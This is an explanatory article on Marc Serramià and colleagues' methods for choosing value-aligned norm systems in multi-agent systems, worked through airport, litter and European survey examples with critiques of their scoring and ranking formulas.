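# Marc Serramià on computing value-aligned norms for multi-agent systems

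## Serramià's career and the problem of choosing norms

Marc Serramià Amorós is a computer scientist who works on value alignment, which means making the behaviour of an AI system or a society of agents fit given moral values and their order of importance. These societies are multi-agent systems, sets of software or human agents that act in a shared environment, such as self-driving cars on a road or passengers at an airport. Such systems usually rely on norms, which are rules that oblige, permit or prohibit an action in stated conditions. Serramià mainly studies which norms a society should enact, given its values, and how a computer can find them.

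He took a degree in mathematics at the University of Barcelona and a master's in artificial intelligence at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya. His doctorate came from the University of Barcelona and the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) of the Spanish National Research Council, and the thesis won the best-thesis award of the Catalan Association of Artificial Intelligence. Maite Lopez-Sanchez and Juan A. Rodriguez-Aguilar advised it. They are also co-authors of nearly all the papers on choosing norms, so the work is a group's as much as his own. Serramia Amoros (2021), in *Value-aligned norm selection*, the thesis itself, thanks Michael Wooldridge, a co-author at Oxford, for having thought of the problem first. (His publications drop the accents from his name.)

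From January 2022 to September 2023 he was a research associate at King's College London, where he looked for norms that would make smart assistants behave as their users expect, for example about privacy. He then became a lecturer in computer science at City, University of London (now City St George's, University of London), which still listed him in that post in April 2024.

### Aligning a society through its rules

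Serramià explains his idea with speed limits. When Fundación BBVA and the Spanish computing society SCIE gave him a young researcher's prize, he told the foundation that roads have them because we value drivers' lives above a quick arrival (Fundación BBVA, 2023). A speed limit is a norm that depends on ranking one value above another. In his view, AI has no morality and merely optimises a mathematical formula, so people have to supply the ranking. In his acceptance speech, *Discurso de agradecimiento en la ceremonia de entrega de los Premios*, Serramià Amorós (2023) compared AI to medicines, which nobody would sell without knowing their side effects. He said he designs instructions in the form of norms, and that if intelligent agents respect them, their actions will fit our values.

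This is a designer's view of alignment. Training works on one agent at a time, whereas a norm applies to every agent in the system, including those that somebody else built and the designer cannot inspect. The weak point is the "if" in the speech, because the method assumes that agents will obey the norms and does not show that they will. Even a well-chosen norm has no effect on agents that ignore it.

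In *Value-aligned AI*, an essay on the lessons of their first papers, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar distinguish three problems that are all called value alignment. The first is the design of responsible AI systems, which has drawn most of the attention in AI ethics. Researchers in this area study properties such as fairness, accountability or transparency, often one property per study. The second is how an agent can learn to choose value-aligned actions while it interacts with its environment, typically by reinforcement learning. Serramia and his colleagues work on the third, in which a system designer enacts norms to foster value-aligned behaviour. The division is not strict, since a policy maker who cares about fairness can list it among the values and choose norms accordingly.

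Serramià and colleagues assume a decision maker (a policy maker or system designer) who can already list the candidate norms, say how they relate to each other, say which values each one promotes (supports) or demotes (harms), and rank the values. A single norm can promote one value and demote another. Obliging a senior official to report meetings, for example, promotes transparency and demotes security. Each candidate must already be acceptable on its own. They also leave aside the long dispute among Kantian, Rawlsian and Lockean theories over how a society should arrive at its norms, and assume that the society's own values should govern the choice. This is a large assumption, because given a cruel value system, the same procedure would pick the norms that fit it best.

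### Seven rules for an airport border

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, work with the example of a country that must decide which rules to apply at its airport borders. They write a norm as a pair ⟨φ, θ(ρ, a)⟩. Here φ is a precondition, ρ is the role of the agents that must comply, a is the action, and θ is one of three operators: obligation, permission or prohibition. "All agents must show their passports" becomes ⟨∅, Obl(all, show_passport)⟩, with an empty precondition because the rule always holds. The country has seven candidates:

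| Norm | Content | Value it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | Everyone may cross the border | Free movement |
| n2 | Everyone must show an ID | Safety |
| n3 | Everyone must show a passport | Safety |
| n4 | Everyone must pass a security check | Safety |
| n5 | Everyone must fill in a customs form | Safety |
| n6 | Foreign travellers must fill in a customs form | Safety |
| n7 | Local travellers must fill in a customs form | Safety |

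The two values on the right and the order between them make up the value system. Formally, it is a pair ⟨V, ⪰⟩, where V is a non-empty set of moral values and ⪰ is a ranking, an order that allows ties but compares every pair of values. The group had used other kinds of order in earlier papers. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) did not allow ties, and *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) let the decision maker leave some values uncompared.

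A norm system is any subset of the candidate norms, including the empty set and the full set. Seven candidate norms therefore yield 2⁷ = 128 norm systems, and the decision maker must pick one.

Many of the 128 combinations make no sense, because the norms are not independent of each other. Two norms are mutually exclusive when a society cannot enact both at once. Since n1 lets everyone cross the border without any demands, it is exclusive with each of the other six. Two norms are substitutable when they are interchangeable, as n2 and n3 are, because an ID and a passport are alternative travel documents. An airport could still ask for both, but the second demand would be redundant, as Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues concede about a similar pair of rules. One norm generalises another when it regulates the same thing with a wider scope, as n5 does with n6 and n7. The group calls the candidates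 and these relations together a norm net.

A norm system is sound if it has no conflict and no redundancy. Two norms conflict if they are exclusive. A system is redundant if it contains two substitutable norms, or a norm and a more general version of it. Under the 2020 definition, a sound norm system also cannot contain all the norms that a single norm directly generalises, if there are two or more of them. The motive is that specific norms can add up to the general one. For example, n6 and n7 together bind exactly the people whom n5 binds, so enacting both amounts to enacting n5. But the rule also forbids sets of norms that do not add up to the general one. If the only specific versions of a general norm applied to students and to pensioners, the rule would forbid enacting both, even though together they would not cover everyone the general norm binds.

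### From relations to inequalities

To hand the problem to a computer, Serramia and colleagues give each norm a variable, x1 to x7, which equals 1 if the norm system contains the norm and 0 if it does not. The norm system {n2, n4} is then the vector (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The ban on enacting n1 and n2 together becomes x1 + x2 ≤ 1, because the sum reaches 2 only when both are in. The whole airport needs ten inequalities:

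- for exclusivity, x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 + x3 ≤ 1, and so on up to x1 + x7 ≤ 1;
- for substitutability, x2 + x3 ≤ 1;
- for generalisation, x5 + x6 ≤ 1 and x5 + x7 ≤ 1;
- for the two specific form rules together, x6 + x7 < 2.

These cut the 128 norm systems to 25, including the empty one. One is {n1} alone. The other 24 combine at most one of the two documents (three options), an optional security check (two), and at most one of the three form rules (four).

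Adding a linear quantity to maximise makes this a binary integer program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which every variable is 0 or 1. The papers mostly call it a "linear program", but a plain linear program would allow fractional values, such as half a norm, and would be much easier to solve. Standard software such as CPLEX or Gurobi accepts binary integer programs, and Serramià and colleagues show that the number of inequalities grows only in proportion to the number of relations between norms.

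Their 2018 version of the inequalities contains a mistake. It requires a norm system to contain fewer than all of a norm's children (the norms it directly generalises). With two children, this is the rule just described, but with one child it becomes x < 1, which forces x to be 0. If the airport had n5 and n6 but no n7, the form for foreigners could never enter any norm system, even one without n5. The same inequality appears in the 2017 preprint, where Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues also state that any single norm, taken alone, satisfies all the constraints, which is false for an only child. The 2020 paper fixes the problem by applying the rule only to norms with more than one child.

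### Why the search is hard

Checking 128 norm systems one by one is easy, but fifty candidate norms would give about 10¹⁵ systems. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues had in mind places like Madrid's online participation portal, which was hosting more than two thousand local proposals. The problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can avoid this growth in every case. An algorithm that solved every instance quickly would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

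The proof uses a classic graph problem. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them, and finding the largest one in a given graph is NP-hard. Any graph can be turned into a norm selection problem by making each vertex a norm and each edge an exclusivity relation, with every norm counting for 1. A sound norm system is then an independent set, and the best one is the largest. So a method that could always choose norms quickly could also find maximum independent sets quickly. The airport example is in effect such a graph, with seven vertices and ten edges, since each of its ten inequalities forbids one pair of norms.

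That is the 2017 argument, in which the only goal is to include as many norms as possible. Serramià and colleagues repeat it for a problem that also minimises cost, with each norm costing 1, but it does not quite work there. They count a norm system as optimal if no rival both represents more norms and costs less. Since a system with more norms always costs more, no rival can do both, and every sound norm system counts as optimal. The problem is still NP-hard, because the decision maker may give cost no weight. The result also extends to choosing by moral values, because if each norm has its own value and all the values rank equally, the best norm system is again the largest sound one. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, so it does not rule out solving ordinary ones efficiently.

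### Choosing by coverage and cost

Twenty-five options at the airport are sound, so soundness alone cannot decide among them. The group's first solution to this problem used no moral values. In *Automating Decision Making to Help Establish Norm-Based Regulations*, the short conference version of the 2017 work, Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues chose norms by two criteria: coverage and cost. Because all the candidate norms are desirable, the chosen norms should represent as many of them as possible, which the paper calls "representation power". Costs could include political or social ones if they could be quantified.

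Their airport had five norms: free crossing, passport registration, a form for everyone, a form for locals and a form for visitors. The budget was 5. Free crossing cost nothing, the form for everyone cost 5, and the other three norms cost 2 each. The forms for locals and visitors each counted one half towards coverage and the other norms counted 1 each, out of a maximum of 3. Half of a norm system's score came from the share of coverage it achieved and half from the share of the budget it saved. Free crossing alone scores 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.67, and passport registration alone scores 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 3/5, or about 0.47. The solver returned free crossing. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues then raised the cost of free crossing to 6, because unchecked passports might cause political problems with neighbouring countries. That put free crossing over budget, and the solver returned passport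 registration instead.

The 6 decides the outcome. Although it is entered as a price, it represents a judgement that open borders are bad in a certain respect, not an expense the border authority has to pay.

The longer preprint already adds moral values as a third criterion. When Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues rank free movement above safety and switch off the other two criteria, they obtain free crossing for everyone plus a form for either locals or visitors, with both options equally good. This is strange because n1, the free-crossing norm, was supposed to let people cross without doing anything else. It happens because the norm net marks free crossing as exclusive with the universal form but not with the two partial forms, and a norm's children do not inherit its exclusivity. In 2018 the group still gave free crossing plus a form for locals as an example of a sound norm system. The 2020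 net includes the missing relations, so n1 can only be chosen alone.

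## Choosing norms by adding scores or by ranking

A value system ranks only individual values, for example free movement above safety. Choosing among sound norm systems (those without conflict or redundancy) by computer requires an order over whole sets of norms. In 2018 the group produced this order by giving each value a number and adding the numbers up. In 2020 Serramià, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar argued that such sums can contradict the value system they are based on, and they built a ranking instead.

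### Turning an order of values into numbers

*Exploiting Moral Values to Choose the Right Norms*, written for the 2018 Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), was the first conference paper on the scoring method. Lopez-Sanchez is the first author in AIES's *Accepted Papers* (2018), but Serramia Amoros puts his own name first when he cites the paper in his thesis.

*Ethics in norm decision making* (Serramia, 2018) summarises the method. The decision maker puts the values in a strict order and states which of them each norm promotes. The least preferred value has a utility of 1, and every other value has a utility of 1 plus the sum of the utilities of all the values below it, so four values get 8, 4, 2 and 1. A norm's score is the total utility of the values it promotes, and a norm system's score is the total of its norms' scores. Since 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, a norm that promotes only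 the top value outscores a norm that promotes the other three.

*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, which followed at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems that July, added degrees of support. Permitting a building in a park harms ecology less than permitting someone to cut down a large forest, and recording only whether a norm promotes a value cannot capture that difference. Serramia and colleagues therefore ask for a support rate between −1 (the norm totally demotes the value) and 1 (it totally promotes it), with 0 for a neutral norm. They multiply each rate by the value's utility and add the products to get the norm's score.

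They also allowed ties and uncompared values, and changed the utility to

u(v) = ε + the utilities of the values immediately below v,

where ε is a random number above 0 and at most 1, drawn separately for each value. With every ε set to 1, four values in a row now get 4, 3, 2 and 1. A norm that promotes the lower three scores 6 and beats a norm that promotes only the top one, so the new formula loses the protection that doubling gave.

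The method uses the random terms to prevent ties between sets of values. For the same reason, it flips a coin to rank two equally preferred values. If both rank above a third, one gets a utility of 3 and the other 2, depending on the coin flip (again with every ε at 1). Two runs on the same input can therefore recommend different norms for reasons unrelated to the decision maker's preferences.

The full objective combines values with the older criteria of coverage and cost:

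maximise w_r × (share of coverage) + w_c × (share of budget saved) + w_v × (value score ÷ V_max).

The decision maker sets the three weights, which add up to 1. V_max is the sum of the scores of all the candidate norms, and dividing the value score by it is meant to put that score on the same scale as the other two terms.

### The airport example with demotion

The AAMAS paper applies this to the five-norm airport example from 2017. The norms are free crossing (n1), passport registration (n2), and forms for everyone (n3), for locals (n4) and for visitors (n5). Values are the only criterion, and free movement ranks above safety. Free crossing totally promotes free movement and totally demotes safety, and the other four norms do the reverse. According to Serramià and colleagues, the solver returns {n1, n4} or {n1, n5}.

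Their formulas give a different answer. With utilities of 2 for free movement and 1 for safety, n1 scores 2 − 1 = +1 and each of the others scores 1 − 2 = −1. Adding a form requirement to free crossing lowers the total from 1 to 0, so {n1} should be chosen. Other draws of the random terms change the size of these scores but not their signs.

Dividing by V_max makes things worse because the five scores add up to 1 − 4 = −3, and dividing by a negative number reverses the order.

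| Norm system | Value score | Score ÷ −3 | Score if demotion is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| {n1} | 1 | −1/3 | 2 |
| {n1, n4} or {n1, n5} | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| {n2, n4} or {n2, n5} | −2 | 2/3 | 2 |

The objective as written selects passport registration plus a form, which is the worst of these options for a society that puts free movement first. The published answer appears only in the last column. It matches the 2017 answer of Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, who had left demotion out, so the 2018 paper probably carried that answer over. The objective is easy to fix because any positive constant would work as a normaliser, for example the sum of the positive scores alone.

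### How fast a solver finds the answer

In the AAMAS paper, Serramià and colleagues also tested whether the problem, which is NP-hard, can be solved in practice. They first left values out and generated artificial norm nets of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 norms. They varied the generalisation hierarchies, the number of exclusive pairs and the budget, which gave 270 settings, and ran each setting 100 times on a desktop PC. The hardest cases took about 1.6 seconds with 500 norms, 7 seconds with 1,000 and 280 seconds with 5,000.

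Solving time depended mainly on the number of generalisation relations per exclusivity relation, and little on the budget. It was close to zero when this ratio was high and rose steeply as the ratio approached zero. The group's explanation is that once a solver picks a general norm, it can drop all the specific norms beneath it, but when two general norms are exclusive, it has to search the specific ones. However, the group's generator produced more exclusive pairs whenever it produced fewer generalisations, so the two effects cannot be separated in these runs.

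They then added values to the hardest kind of net, which has no generalisation, with about one value for every 33 norms and equal weights for the three criteria. At 5,000 norms, the median time rose from 199 seconds without values to 227 seconds with randomly assigned values, a 14% increase, though the paper's text gives a figure of up to 20%. At 500 norms there was no difference. Values that clearly separated the norms reduced the time. When 80% of the norms supported the least preferred values, the median at 5,000 norms was 191 seconds, because a solver can discard low-scoring norms.

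These times would suit the group's intended use. Parlement et Citoyens, a French website where citizens help to draft laws, had collected 1,411 proposed articles in 11 consultations by November 2017. However, every support rate in the tests with values was 1, so no norm demoted any value. V_max was therefore always positive, and these tests could not reveal the fault in the normaliser.

### Three lesser norms against one greater

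In 2020 Serramia and colleagues argued against their own method of adding scores. In the seven-norm airport example, where free movement again ranks first, free crossing scores 2, while a passport rule, a security check and a customs form score 1 each. Because the three checks total 3, adding scores selects them over free crossing, even though the society prefers free movement.

This calculation simplifies the 2018 method by setting every random term to 1. Under the published formula, the result would depend on chance. Free crossing would score ε₁ + ε₂ and the three checks would score 3ε₂, so free crossing would win only if ε₁ were more than twice ε₂. If the draws are uniform, that happens one time in four. This supports the objection, because the decision maker never chose those odds.

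The calculation also leaves out demotion, which matters more. In the 2018 example, the safety norms totally demoted free movement. With those rates, the three checks score −3 and free crossing scores +1, so the objection fails in the setting the group had used to present the method.

The problem remains for what Serramia and colleagues call "mediocre norms" in their essay *Value-aligned AI*. These neither promote nor demote the most preferred values, but they have small positive scores because they promote something else. Enough of them will outweigh a norm that promotes what the society cares about most. This can happen even if they slightly demote a preferred value. If each check had a support rate of −0.1 for free movement, it would still score 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and three checks would total 2.4, more than the 2 scored by a free-crossing norm that is neutral towards safety.

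The essay also criticizes the need for numerical input. A policy maker may know that a customs form promotes safety but have no basis for rating that effect 0.4 rather than 0.6, and the choice can bias the result. The essay therefore recommends qualitative methods, in which the decision maker describes the link between a norm and a value with labels, or as present or absent.

### From ranked values to ranked norm systems

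The 2020 method uses the simplest of these inputs, which is whether or not each norm promotes a given value. Serramià and colleagues add two consistency conditions. A general norm must promote every value that its more specific versions promote, and mutually exclusive norms may not promote the same value. The second condition is too strict, because driving on the left and driving on the right are mutually exclusive norms that both promote safety, but the later proofs do not depend on this condition.

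The method goes from values to norm systems in three steps. The first, preference induction, replaces each value with the set of norms that promote it. In the airport example, free movement becomes {n1} and safety becomes {n2, …, n7}. Since free movement ranks first, {n1} ranks above {n2, …, n7}.

The definition of this step can make two sets of norms tie even though only one of them serves the most important value. Suppose that one norm alone promotes the first and third values, and another norm alone promotes the second. The set containing the first norm then has to rank both above and below the set containing the second, so the two sets tie. Keeping a separate entry for each value would avoid this.

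The second step derives a ranking of single norms from the ranking of sets. It uses lex-cel (short for "lexicographic excellence"), a rule from social choice theory that Giulia Bernardi, Roberto Lucchetti and Stefano Moretti published in 2019. Lex-cel counts how often each item appears in the best class of sets, then in the second-best class, and so on. It compares two items by their first counts and uses later counts only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words.

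Induction has ranked only two of the airport's 128 norm systems, so the group puts the other 126 together in a bottom class. Each norm belongs to 64 of the 128 systems. For n1, {n1} is in the top class and the other 63 are in the bottom class, so its counts are (1, 0, 63). The other six norms each have counts of (0, 1, 63). Lex-cel compares the top-class counts first, so n1 ranks above the other six, which tie. Grouping the 126 systems together does no harm because lex-cel's results do not depend on how the worst class is arranged. Bernardi and colleagues proved that lex-cel is the only rule with this property and three others, one of which is that an item's name must not affect its rank.

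The third step uses the ranking of norms to rank sets of norms. The group devised anti-lex-cel for this. It counts how many norms a system contains from each class of equally ranked norms and compares the counts in the same dictionary fashion. {n1} has the counts (1, 0), {n1, n2, n4} has (1, 2) and {n2, n4, n5} has (0, 3), so {n1, n2, n4} ranks first, {n1} second and {n2, n4, n5} third. But n1 is exclusive with n2 and n4, so {n1, n2, n4} is not sound. The highest-ranked sound system is {n1}, so the airport lets everyone cross.

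Serramià and colleagues prove that anti-lex-cel satisfies two axioms. The first, order dominance, requires that a single norm ranks above any set made up only of lower-ranked norms, so by definition the three border checks cannot win. The second, size dominance, requires that adding a norm never makes a system worse.

### Why a sum can reproduce the ranking

Ranking every norm system is infeasible when there are hundreds of norms. The group's main theorem avoids this by giving coefficients that make a sum agree exactly with the ranking.

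The norms in the lowest class get a coefficient of 1. A norm in any higher class gets 1 more than the total of all the coefficients in the classes below it. The airport's six safety norms add up to 6, so n1 gets 7, and the objective is

maximise 7x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + x6 + x7.

Under the inequalities for soundness, the safety norms can contribute at most 3, and the solver returns {n1}.

The proof uses the same principle as ordinary numbers, where one extra hundred outweighs any combination of tens and units digits. In the highest class where two norm systems' counts differ, the system with more norms gains at least one coefficient of that class. The other system cannot make up the difference, even with every norm from all the lower classes. So one system ranks above another exactly when its sum is larger, and the solver's best sound system is also the top sound system in the ranking. If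 several systems tie for first, the solver may return any of them.

This result weakens the essay's claim that mediocre norms come from adding utilities, a problem Serramià and colleagues expect wherever people use utilities to align behaviour with values. The ranking method also ends by adding numbers, and the old scoring method would have chosen free crossing too if free movement had a utility of 7 and safety a utility of 1. The mediocre norms in 2018 came from the particular utilities used, which did not account for how many norms supported the less important value.

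### What the ranking gives up

The ranking method allows no trade-offs between classes. If a hundred safety norms were exclusive with free crossing, the coefficient of n1 would rise to 101 and the method would still choose free crossing. It would do so even if free crossing promoted free movement only slightly, because the method ignores how strongly a norm promotes a value. Some societies may want to give a value such absolute priority, but many people who rank free movement above safety would not give up a lot of safety for a little more free movement. Ranking values does not specify how much more one matters than another. The scoring method uses arbitrary numbers for this, and the ranking method assumes absolute priority, although the 2020 paper presents it as relying only on the information that the decision maker has.

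Within a class, the method again favors larger numbers of norms. When free movement and safety rank equally, all seven norms have a coefficient of 1, and three safety norms outscore free crossing by 3 to 1 because the list contains more safety norms that are compatible with one another. Someone drafting the candidates could increase this lead by splitting the security check into separate checks of bags and passengers.

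Systems can also tie despite differences that a policy maker would care about. When safety ranks first, Serramia and colleagues name two best systems, {n2, n4, n5} and {n3, n4, n5}, each with an identity document, a security check and a form for everyone. But a form for foreigners only (n6) or for locals only (n7) counts as much as the universal form, so six systems tie for first place. The solver could therefore return a system that requires the form only from foreigners, because the objective doesn't penalize this.

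In large problems, the coefficients can also become too large for standard double-precision arithmetic, which represents every whole number exactly only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵. A norm's coefficient is the product of (class size + 1) over all lower classes. With seventeen classes of ten norms, the top coefficient is 11¹⁶, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁶. In a problem the size of the largest from 2018, with about 150 classes of 33 norms, it would have more than 200 digits. A solver could avoid such numbers by maximising the count in the top class, fixing it, and moving down one class at a time, but it would then have to solve many problems instead of one. The 2020 paper reports no solving times.

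The paper leaves demotion to future work, so a norm that promotes the top value but badly harms the second counts the same as one that promotes the top value and harms nothing. Size dominance is also harder to defend once norms can do harm, because adding a norm may then make a system worse.

In his thesis, Serramia Amoros keeps both methods, with scores for decision makers who can put numbers on the link between norms and values, and rankings for those who cannot. He also extends lex-cel to labels for different degrees of promotion and demotion, so a decision maker could mark the universal form as better for safety than the form for foreigners. When the group returned to adding scores in 2023, it calculated each norm's support for a value from moral judgements of the action the norm regulates.

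## Deriving a norm's score from moral judgements of actions

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea in ethics that norms regulate actions and values are standards for judging them. How far a norm promotes or demotes a value should therefore follow from how the regulated action is judged by that value. If lying is wrong by the standard of honesty, a ban on lying promotes honesty and permission to lie demotes it. The decision maker still has to supply numbers, but one judgement of lying determines the scores of every norm about lying.

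### Two judgements of each action

An action includes its context, so cleaning up garbage that blocks your way is a different action from cleaning up all the garbage you can see. Each value judges each action a with two numbers between −1 and 1:

- α⁺(a) is how praiseworthy it is to perform the action;
- α⁻(a) is how praiseworthy it is to skip it.

Positive numbers mean praise, negative numbers mean blame, and 0 means that the value is neutral. A value's judgements of performing and skipping an action, α⁺(a) and α⁻(a), are linked only by the condition α⁺(a) × α⁻(a) ≤ 0, so they cannot both be positive or both be negative.

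Two numbers can separate duties from acts of generosity. Keeping a promise earns little praise, but breaking one earns blame, so the two judgements might be 0 and −1. Donating a kidney to a stranger earns a lot of praise, but not donating deserves no blame, so the judgements might be 1 and 0.

A promotion function turns these judgements into a degree of promotion between −1 and 1 for each pair of a norm and a value. Serramia and colleagues require it to meet several conditions:

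- The result depends only on the two judgements and on whether the norm obliges, permits or prohibits the action.
- Obliging and permitting the same action cannot have opposite effects on a value, and prohibiting it cannot have the same effect as either.
- If a value is neutral about both performing and skipping an action, every norm about that action scores 0.
- If performing the action is praiseworthy, obliging or permitting it cannot demote the value and prohibiting it cannot promote the value. If performing it is blameworthy, the reverse holds, and obliging it must be at least as bad as permitting it.

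Many functions meet these conditions. The paper proposes a linear one:

- obligation: (α⁺ − α⁻) ÷ 2
- permission: ε × (α⁺ − α⁻) ÷ 2
- prohibition: −(α⁺ − α⁻) ÷ 2

The decision maker chooses ε, a number from 0 to 1. At 0, permissions have no weight, and at 1 they have as much weight as obligations. This ε is unrelated to the random ε in the 2018 formula.

This formula uses only the difference between the two judgements, so it cannot distinguish actions that are good to perform from actions that are bad to skip. Obliging people to keep promises scores (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and obliging them to donate a kidney also scores (1 − 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Under the philosophical rule that the paper starts from, an obligation promotes a value if the action is good to perform and bad to skip, while a permission only requires that the action is good to perform. Kidney donation would therefore call for a permission.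 A function could follow this rule and still meet the listed conditions, but the linear one always scores the obligation at least as high as the permission.

### From promotion to a norm system

To combine several values, the method gives each one a weight, called its relevance. As in the first 2018 version, a value's relevance is 1 plus the sum of the relevances of the values ranked below it, with no random terms. But tied values now share one relevance, which the sum counts only once. If three values tie for last place, each gets 1 and the value above them gets 2, so a norm that fully promotes the three lower values scores 3, while one that fully promotes the top value scores 2.

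As in 2018, the method then multiplies promotion by relevance and adds up the products over all values and all norms in the system. The total, called the alignment score, is therefore still open to the objection about mediocre norms. The method drops coverage and cost from the objective and no longer uses the faulty normaliser.

Serramia and colleagues again use a binary integer program to find the sound norm system with the highest score. They also simplify soundness, which now rules out only exclusive pairs and pairs in which one norm generalises the other. This removes the awkward rule about enacting all the specific versions of a general norm, but it creates a loophole in the airport example, where the norm for foreigners and the norm for locals could now both be enacted. If each scored as much as the universal norm, together they would score twice as much for the same requirement.

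The formulas also make a permission's total score always ε times that of the corresponding obligation. If the obligation scores above 0, the permission can only tie with it when ε is 1, and otherwise scores lower. If the obligation scores below 0, the permission scores 0 or below, so enacting neither is at least as good. When both are candidates, choosing the permission therefore never gives a higher total than the best alternative, unless the obligation conflicts with some other norm. The paper describes an ε close to 1 as favouring permissions, but a higher ε only helps them against norms about other actions.

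### Cleaning up litter or kicking it aside

The paper's running example is a game in which agents walk from one point to another and may find garbage in their way. The three candidate norms are that agents must clean up garbage that blocks their way, that they must clean up all the garbage they see, and that they may kick garbage aside. The permission is exclusive with both obligations, and the wider obligation generalises the narrower one, so a sound norm system contains at most one of the three.

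The two values are civility and timeliness. When garbage is in the way, cleaning it up scores 0.8 for civility and leaving it scores 0, because the garbage does not belong to the agent. For timeliness, cleaning scores −0.5 and leaving it scores 0.5. The obligation to clean therefore promotes civility by (0.8 − 0) ÷ 2 = 0.4 and demotes timeliness by 0.5. The more important value has a relevance of 2, the other has a relevance of 1, and ε is 1.

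| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Score if civility ranks first | Score if timeliness ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean garbage in the way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Must clean all visible garbage | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| May kick garbage aside | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

When civility ranks first, the solver returns the narrower duty to clean. Reversing the ranking gives both duties negative scores, and the solver returns the permission to kick litter.

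The choice of norm depends on the weights as well as the ranking. Suppose the society also cares about privacy and tradition, which rank between civility and timeliness and have no bearing on litter. Civility now has a relevance of 8 and timeliness still has 1. The narrower duty scores 8 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 2.7, but the wider one scores 8 × 0.5 − 1 = 3, so agents must now clean up everything they see. This happens even though the society's judgements about litter and its preference for civility over timeliness have not changed. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that no relevance function is universal and that theirs is only an example, but any decision maker who starts from a ranking needs one.

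### Adoption and divorce in three countries

Serramia and colleagues demonstrated the method with data from the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey of Europeans' beliefs. They imagined policy makers in Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic who must decide whether to permit or prohibit adoption by same-sex couples, and whether to permit or prohibit divorce when it is justified. The two values were religion and permissiveness.

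The weights came from a question about how important religion is in the respondent's life. The share of respondents who called it important or very important became the relevance of religion, and the remaining share became the relevance of permissiveness.

The judgements came from two other questions. One asked whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 5 (strong disagreement). The other asked whether divorce can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The group rescaled both to run from −1 to 1, with the midpoint at 0. The religious respondents' average answer was used as the judgement of the action for the value of religion, and the other respondents' average as the judgement for permissiveness.

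The survey did not ask about skipping these actions, so the group assumed that α⁻ = −α⁺. With ε set to 1, permitting an action then promotes a value by α⁺, and prohibiting it does the opposite.

| Country | Religion important | Judgement of adoption (religious / others) | Judgement of divorce (religious / others) | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
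| Sweden | 31% | 0.44 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Czech Republic | 22% | −0.09 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Albania | 72% | −0.64 / −0.58 | −0.33 / −0.18 | −0.62 | −0.29 |

For adoption in Sweden, the calculation is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56. The weights are 0.31 and 0.69, which add up to 1, and the judgements are 0.44 and 0.61. The method recommends permitting both adoption and divorce in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and prohibiting both in Albania.

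The group left out norms that would oblige people to adopt or divorce because these did not seem reasonable candidates, but the method would not have rejected them. With ε at 1, a duty for Swedish same-sex couples to adopt would have tied with permission at 0.56, and with any smaller ε the duty would have scored higher.

The Albanian result on divorce is also strange, because the norm applies only to justified divorces. The average Albanian answer was about 4.2 out of 10 when converted back to the original scale, which suggests that many respondents think divorce is sometimes justified. The method treats anything below 5.5 as disapproval, so it recommends banning even justified divorces.

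### Why the values drop out

Under these assumptions, the score for permitting an action is

(share of religious people × their average answer) + (share of other people × their average answer).

This is the average answer of the whole population, apart from small differences due to rounding and skipped questions. Dividing the respondents into two groups by any other trait, such as age, and treating those groups as the values would give the same scores. The method therefore recommends permission whenever the average answer is on the favourable side of the midpoint, which a policy maker could check without any value system.

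In five of the six cases, the religious and non-religious averages have the same sign, so no positive weights could reverse the recommendation. The exception is adoption in the Czech Republic. If religion ranked first there, with the standard weights of 2 and 1, the score for permission would be 2 × (−0.09) + 0.12 = −0.06, and the method would recommend a ban.

Serramià and colleagues conclude from the case that how a society interprets its values matters as well as how it ranks them, since religious Swedes are more favourable to both actions than non-religious Albanians are. But it's odd to say that permissiveness, as Albanians interpret it, counts against same-sex adoption with a score of −0.58. The more natural reading is that most Albanians who don't consider religion important also disapprove of same-sex adoption. The survey measured what groups of people think of an action, which is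 not the same as whether a value supports it. Serramià and colleagues present their choice of values and assumptions only as an illustration, and the calculation would not reduce to an average, as it does in this case, if the judgements and weights came from separate sources.

### Minorities and the limits of adding up

An average is a poor guide when a norm mostly affects a minority. The Albanian norms would stop same-sex couples from adopting because the general public doubts that they make good parents. The couples' own answers count no more than anyone else's, even though they would lose the chance to have a family. The method also doesn't require a large majority before it restricts people. The Czech score of 0.07 corresponds to an average answer of about 2.85, where 3 is neutral, so a small shift in opinion would turn a permission into a ban.

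A decision maker could protect minorities by removing discriminatory norms from the list of candidates, as the group did with the absurd obligations. This fits the assumption that every candidate is acceptable on its own, but the protection then depends entirely on whoever writes the list. The decision maker could instead add equal treatment as a value. This is awkward to express because the framework uses values to judge actions, and the ban itself violates equal treatment, while a couple's choice not to adopt does not.

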